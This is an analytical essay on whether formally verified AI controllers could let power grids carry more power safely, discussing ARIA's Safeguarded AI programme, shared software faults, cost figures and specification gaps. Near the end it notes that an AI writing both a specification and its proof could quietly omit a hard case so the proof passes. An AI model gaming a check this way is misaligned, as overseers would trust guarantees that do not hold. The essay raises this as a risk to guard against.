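Software faults are a particular concern because many devices can contain the same mistake, and the N-1 rule does not test for that case. Bell warns that even thorough compliance testing may miss such a mistake.

Suppose an operator relies on fifty batteries, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance that five or more fail together is about one in 7,000. If instead a shared software error makes them all fail under the same conditions, the chance of losing all fifty is 1%. The average number of failures is half a battery in both cases, so an operator who looked only at the average would not notice the difference.

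Formal verification suits this kind of fault well. Testing fifty identical controllers with the same inputs reveals no more about their shared software than testing one. A proof for every input in the stated range includes combinations that no one tested, and it applies to every identical copy. The cost of the proof is also spread over all the devices, so it is easier to justify for a popular battery controller than for one built for a single power station.

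The proof has to cover the installed settings as well as the program, because correct software with the wrong settings could still fail in many plants at once. Power Magazine reports that several Spanish power plants appeared to use manufacturers' default settings, which did not provide all the voltage support that the grid rules require.

Even if the settings match the specification, the specification may be wrong. In the British power cut, 29 trains of two related types shut down when frequency fell below 49 Hz, and 22 of them would not restart until a technician arrived. This was the main cause of disruption on the lines into two large London stations. Ofgem found that the trains' protection settings appeared to follow one reading of the standard for railway power supplies, which allows trains to disconnect below 49 Hz. If the designers had specified the permanent lock-out too, a proof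 would have confirmed that the trains did as intended, but someone would still have had to consider whether so many trains should stop at once and stay stopped.

Devices that each work correctly can also cause problems by acting at the same time. Bell gives the example of electric vehicles and heating systems that all switch on when the price changes, and suggests small random delays to spread them out. A proof about one charger would not reveal this problem, because it appears only in a model of many chargers.

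Software updates let a manufacturer correct an error in all its equipment at once, but they can spread a new error just as widely. Bell wants the system operator to be able to manage updates, partly so that the operator's models continue to match the equipment on the grid. Each update that changed a verified controller's behaviour would need a new proof before installation. The proof would take time, and a delay can do harm when the existing software is faulty. Hornsea's software was due to be fixed four days after the power cut.

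## Would provable safety let grids carry more power?

ARIA argues that grid operators leave capacity unused because they can't see how close they are to a blackout, and that AI controllers with a mathematical guarantee could recover some of it. Dalrymple (2025), then director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, writes in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* that operators keep fossil-fuel plants ready even when renewable power is available because they "naturally err on the side of caution". According to Dalrymple, an AI system could monitor more data than a control room can, update forecasts more often and use batteries better. Dalrymple thinks that doubts about safety, more than any lack of ability, keep such systems from being used.

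More testing would not remove those doubts, in Dalrymple's view. Tests cover a tiny fraction of possible conditions, and engineers who patch the faults they find may create new ones. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, asked for a stronger statement:

for every starting condition C in a stated family, P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p

The family can be infinite, in which case no set of tests could cover it. But p is not zero, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

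Under this plan, AI would help engineers write a model of the grid and its safety limits, train a controller and search for the proof. A simple program would check the proof. Once the controller was running, a monitor would compare the grid with the model, and a backup controller would take over if the safety check failed.

### What ARIA's figures measure

ARIA has published two figures for the cost of balancing Britain's grid. *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gave £7 billion for 2022–23, without a source, and Dalrymple's essay gave over £3 billion a year. The total was £2.7 billion in 2024–25, according to pv magazine, and £3.09 billion the year after, so Dalrymple's figure was slightly high for the first year and about right for the second. The £7 billion figure is more than twice either total. Gas was exceptionally expensive in 2022–23,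 but ARIA may also have included costs that NESO counts elsewhere.

Both figures include costs that would remain even if operators kept no safety margin. In March 2026, for example, NESO identified nine joints in transmission equipment that tended to overheat, which cost up to £4.8 million that month. A learned controller could not have repaired them. NESO's *Balancing costs* adds that reducing these costs may require investment elsewhere, so users' bills may not fall by as much.

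Dalrymple's 2024 thesis also mentions billions of pounds, the value ARIA wanted full deployment to have in whichever field it chose for a demonstration. Grid balancing was one of several candidates. The figure is a net present value, which adds up the benefits of future years and counts later years for less. The programme's newer thesis refers to hundreds of millions of pounds a year, which is much the same claim. At the 3.5% discount rate the British government uses for public projects, £200 million a year for 20 years is worth about £2.8 billion today.

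Controllers would have to cut Britain's balancing costs by about 6.5% to save £200 million a year, which is ambitious but not absurd. NESO calculates that its intertrips and some of its contracts for voltage and stability services saved about £118.6 million between April 2025 and February 2026, and none of these requires a learned controller. ARIA's £59 million budget for the whole programme would have covered about five days of balancing costs in March 2026. If success were worth £2.8 billion, a chance of success just over 2% would justify that budget, excluding the cost of putting the results to use.

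### The programme's change of course

ARIA gave up most of its plans for grids before anyone could test the claim. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), listed real-time power dispatch among the possible applications. The most ambitious goal was for an operator in some field to be using a verified system by 2028. Nine teams joined the first phase, with SAGEflex among the projects, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). A second phase, worth about £8 million, would have paid two to four teams to build a product ready for use.

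In November 2025 ARIA stopped the £18 million strand of the programme that would have developed the machine learning. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA later also dropped the second phase for grids and other physical systems. *Safeguarded AI* states that first-phase projects would continue to their scheduled end, with possible extensions for a few.

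Nora Ammann then succeeded Dalrymple as director and published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it, she gives priority to software tools for writing and checking proofs, with cybersecurity as their first use. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. Energy dispatch is still listed as a possible use, but the programme ends in 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether it will call for applications again that year. Without the second phase, a grid operator is unlikely to be using one of the programme's products by 2028.

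These decisions had little to do with grids, so they are not evidence that verified controllers would fail on one. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to provide powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan assumed that developers might not release the riskiest models openly, an assumption ARIA now considers false.

The cybersecurity work could still affect margins. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections that used to run on dedicated wires and now use the internet, including those of power grids. An intertrip depends on such a connection. If an attacker blocked many intertrips at once, they would fail together, which the N-1 rule does not cover. A firewall that ruled out some of these attacks would make it safer to rely on corrective action, although it would not help when a storm brings down the cable.

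### Whether operators hold back because they cannot see

Dalrymple's argument holds only if ignorance is a main reason for the margins and a proof can remove that ignorance. This is true of only some risks.

| What the margin covers | Does the operator hold it out of ignorance? | What a proof about a controller could change |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of equipment | Only about when a fault will come | Nothing directly, though a trusted response could replace part of the margin |
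| Forecast error | Yes, about weather and demand | It could show that a schedule copes with a stated range of errors, but not narrow the range |
| Errors of measurement or of the grid model | Yes | Very little, because the proof relies on the same model |
| Failure of an automatic control | Partly | It could rule out design errors that the specification covers |
| Slowness of human response | No | It could persuade an operator to let a fast controller act without approval |

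Dalrymple also assumes that operators who knew the grid's safe limit would run closer to it, but sometimes they would have to move further away. Before the Spanish blackout and the 2021 split of Europe's grid, the operators' security checks had missed the danger. If they had understood the risk better, they would have run more power plants or carried less power, so the extra safety would have cost money.

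In Texas, the operator can see its margin perfectly well and keeps it because of a policy.

Stability limits support Dalrymple's argument better, because operators set many of them conservatively when they don't have time to run detailed simulations. If there were a proven bound on how often a trained classifier labels a dangerous state as safe, operators could rely on the classifier instead and raise some power flows.

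Britain's inertia cut also supports the claim that missing information raises costs. The cut became safer once NESO knew that most small generators had changed their protection settings, though NESO learned this without AI.

In its call for proposals, ARIA warned against fields where the main difficulty is measuring in enough detail, and preferred problems where "there's just a lot of moving parts". Dispatch is that kind of problem when the data are good, but they often aren't. A controller proven safe despite errors as large as those in Swissgrid's substation forecasts would have to be about as cautious as the engineers already are.

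### What a proof is worth on two lines

A fixed intertrip at a few wind farms is enough to raise the flow on the two parallel lines from 1,000 MW to 1,300 MW, the ten-minute rating of a single line. A learned controller becomes useful when the response has to come from, say, thousands of home batteries and heat pumps.

Suppose such a controller aims for a target flow, and in tests the flow never exceeds the target by more than 0.4%. A verifier can prove only that it never exceeds the target by more than 4%. To keep the surviving line within its rating, the operator can set the target at

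1,300 / 1.04 = 1,250 MW when relying on the proof, or

1,300 / 1.004 ≈ 1,295 MW when relying on the tests.

Relying on the proof therefore allows 250 MW more than having no automation, but 45 MW less than trusting the tests. Suppose the proof also cuts the response's failure rate from 1% to 0.1%. The table uses the earlier assumptions of 2,000 congested hours a year, a £40 difference in generating costs and a blackout costing £1 billion.

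| | Flow allowed | Saving a year | Expected damage a year | Net gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 1,000 MW | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Learned controller, relying on tests | 1,295 MW | £23.6 million | £2.0 million | £21.6 million |
| Learned controller, relying on a proof | 1,250 MW | £20.0 million | £0.2 million | £19.8 million |

Automation could save up to £24 million a year at the full 1,300 MW. Making it ten times as reliable adds only £1.8 million. In this case the loose bound costs £3.6 million, so the operator would do slightly better by trusting the tests.

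This result reverses if failures are more costly. With fees of £8 million a year, twice as many faults and a blackout that costs £5 billion, the controller that relies on tests loses £4.4 million a year, and the one with a proof gains £10 million.

The 45 MW is also a real loss only if the bound is too cautious. If a rare combination of conditions pushes the flow 4% above its target, an operator who trusted the tests could put 1,347 MW on the surviving line, 47 MW above its rating. Venzke and colleagues used exact proofs to find real violations of this kind that tests had missed. If the bound is loose, as it partly was for the AC networks that Giraud and colleagues trained, a better verifier could tighten it. Tightening it from 4% to 1% would raise the flow to 1,287 MW, worth about £3 million a year.

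A tenfold cut in the failure rate is probably optimistic. A proof can remove failures caused by the controller's design, but not those caused by a broken communication link, an empty battery or a wrong model. If the latter account for half of all failures, the rate falls to 0.5% at best, and the expected damage falls by only £1 million.

A proof is worth far more if the operator or regulator would otherwise refuse to use the controller, because the alternative is then no automation at all. Let r be the chance of a refusal without a proof, and suppose that a proof always secures acceptance. With the figures in the table, it is worth having if

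r × £19.8 million > (1 − r) × £1.8 million

or when r is above about 8%. That leaves out the cost of producing the proof.

### What operators and regulators accept

There is little published evidence that operators refuse learned controllers because their safety hasn't been proven. The most direct evidence comes from the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, which says that missing safety guarantees have prevented adoption. The project's researchers know the field well, but ARIA funds them to work on such guarantees, and they don't name an operator that refused.

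LF Energy, an organisation for open-source energy software, gives a longer list of barriers. Operators often can't see how an AI system reached its recommendation, research software rarely fits the systems they already use, and most research pays too little attention to the people in the control room. A proof would not make the software easier to install or use, but it might help with the first problem, since an engineer who can't follow the system's reasoning could still rely on the stated limits.

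Operators already accept a good deal of automation without safety proofs, including Britain's battery response and France's NAZA. In December 2023 NESO introduced a platform that sends dispatch instructions in bulk. By March 2026 NESO was dispatching more than fifteen times as much battery energy as in April 2023, though some of that growth must come from added batteries.

So far, operators and public bodies are relying on testing newer AI and using it to give advice. NESO's *AI First design discovery and prototyping* describes a prototype called Volta, which would support decisions in the control room. A tool needs less assurance if a person still approves each action, but the response is then no faster than that person. The European Union is funding a facility to test AI for the energy sector, according to CORDIS's *Accelerating trustworthy AI for Europe's energy transition*. If operators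 come to accept AI because of such tests, a proof of safety will be less useful.

Ofgem's decision on inertia is probably the best guide to what a regulator wants. Ofgem changed its mind because of better evidence and a slower trial. Its questions were about how often power stations fail together and whether the model matched the grid, and a proof about a controller would not have answered them.

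ARIA's form of guarantee also needs a rule based on probability. It sets an upper limit, p, on the probability of harm, which the N-1 rule doesn't include. A regulator would have to choose an acceptable value of p before an operator could use a certified one.

A strict regulator might ask for more than tests can establish. Dalrymple offers nuclear power as a model, where rules often require a chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 a year. With 0.2 faults a year, the two lines would meet that standard only if the response failed less than 0.05% of the time. An engineer would need about 6,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident of that. For fifty such pairs to meet the standard together, the response could fail at most 0.001% of the time, and showing that would take about 300,000 trials. A proof could replace most trials of the software, leaving engineers to test the hardware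 and the communication links.

Proofs might also change who takes the blame after a blackout. If the security standard recognised certified automation, the operator could show an inquiry that it had followed the rules. The operator might value that more than a small reduction in expected damage.

Ammann accepts that a proof has value only if other people are willing to act on it. They need good reason to believe it applies to the installed system, with its current software and settings. Some manufacturers may not want to show a grid operator their control software. Ammann therefore wants proof certificates that an outsider can check without seeing confidential information, and says that existing methods need more work to do this at the necessary scale.

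### Whether the risk would come back

Even if regulators accepted certified controllers, growing demand might use up the extra capacity until blackouts were as likely as before. A 25% increase in the permitted power flow, from 1,000 to 1,250 MW, would cover about 11 years of demand growth at 2% a year, or less than five years at 5%.

Dobson, Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2007) studied this process in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*. In their model, random failures on a simulated grid can overload other lines and spread, and the program cuts off demand if necessary. Over simulated years, demand grows slowly and engineers strengthen the lines involved in each blackout. The grid's margins drift towards a critical point, a level of loading at which the risk of large blackouts rises sharply, because growth and economic pressure raise the loading and strengthening lines after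 blackouts lowers it again.

Near that point, blackout sizes follow a power law, meaning each doubling in size makes a blackout rarer by the same factor. Dobson and colleagues cite records from several countries that suggest the same pattern in real grids. If the factor is two, 2,000 MW blackouts do as much total damage over the years as 1,000 MW ones, so the large ones matter a great deal even though they are rare.

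They also found that some ways of suppressing small blackouts could eventually increase the risk of large ones. Suppose a grid has a £10 million blackout every year and a £5 billion blackout every 50 years, for an average cost of £110 million a year. A controller that prevented all the small blackouts but made the large ones come every 40 years would raise the average to £125 million.

One reply is that even if the risk returns to its old level, users still benefit because the extra flow gives them more cheap power. The objection is more serious if automation raises the risk above that level or hides it.

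The drift in the model is not inevitable either. The simulated engineers strengthen the grid in response to blackouts, but real planners also build ahead of demand, and security standards still apply as demand grows. A regulator could fix p and require more lines or reserve whenever growth would otherwise exceed it. NESO planned to spend a little of the savings from its inertia proposal on extra battery response, rather than keeping the whole gain.

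A good controller could still hide the small failures that planners use to find weak points in a grid. If it resolves fifty overloads a year on the same line, users notice nothing, and the next overload may be too large for it to handle. Operators could deal with this by recording every intervention as a near miss and reviewing the line after a set number of them.

### Cheaper proofs and the specifications they need

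In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann notes that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. At £150,000 per person-year, that is about £4 million, more than twice the £1.8 million annual benefit from higher reliability in the two-line example. AI is making proofs much cheaper to find. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models produced verified code for 27% to 82% of tasks, depending on the proof language. Models have improved considerably since then.

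The operator does not have to trust the AI that finds such a proof, because a small program checks every step. If AI can also produce a new proof overnight when the controller changes, requiring one will hardly delay fixes to faulty software.

Neural networks that control a grid are harder to verify than ordinary code. Ammann concedes that directly proving such a network keeps the grid stable may be infeasible, and suggests training a second network to act as a certificate, much like a Lyapunov function. Checking a certificate can be far easier than finding one, but the check must still cover every state in the stated range, so the size of the grid remains a problem.

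Cheaper proofs do not make a specification correct. Ammann also describes how a team used AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression program, with a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. In symbols, for every file x,

decompress(compress(x)) = x

This fits on one line of text because it concerns only the program. A specification for the two power lines would have to include their ratings in different weather, the faults to prepare for, the delay on the communication link and the behaviour of every device that might respond. Engineers have to measure most of these, and some change from one year to the next.

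AI could help with part of this work. In a 2024 thesis, Dalrymple proposed AI models that would extract equipment data from spreadsheets and drawings, compare them with measurements and suggest corrections. Such a model might find a meter that reports flow in the wrong direction. But if nobody has recorded the voltage at which a solar farm disconnects, someone has to inspect the settings or test the plant.

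People also have to check what the AI writes. If the same system writes both the specification and the proof, it could make the proof easier by leaving a difficult case out of the specification, and the checking program would not detect the omission. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people find gaps in them.

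A gap could arise, for example, in the definition of harm. One example specification in Dalrymple's thesis limits the chance that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Suppose the two lines are carrying 1,250 MW when one fails, and the controller doesn't respond. If the comparison starts at the moment of the fault, the controller has done nothing, so a blackout in the city wouldn't count as harm. But the operator raised the flow from 1,000 MW to 1,250 MW only because it relied on the controller, so the comparison has to start before that increase.
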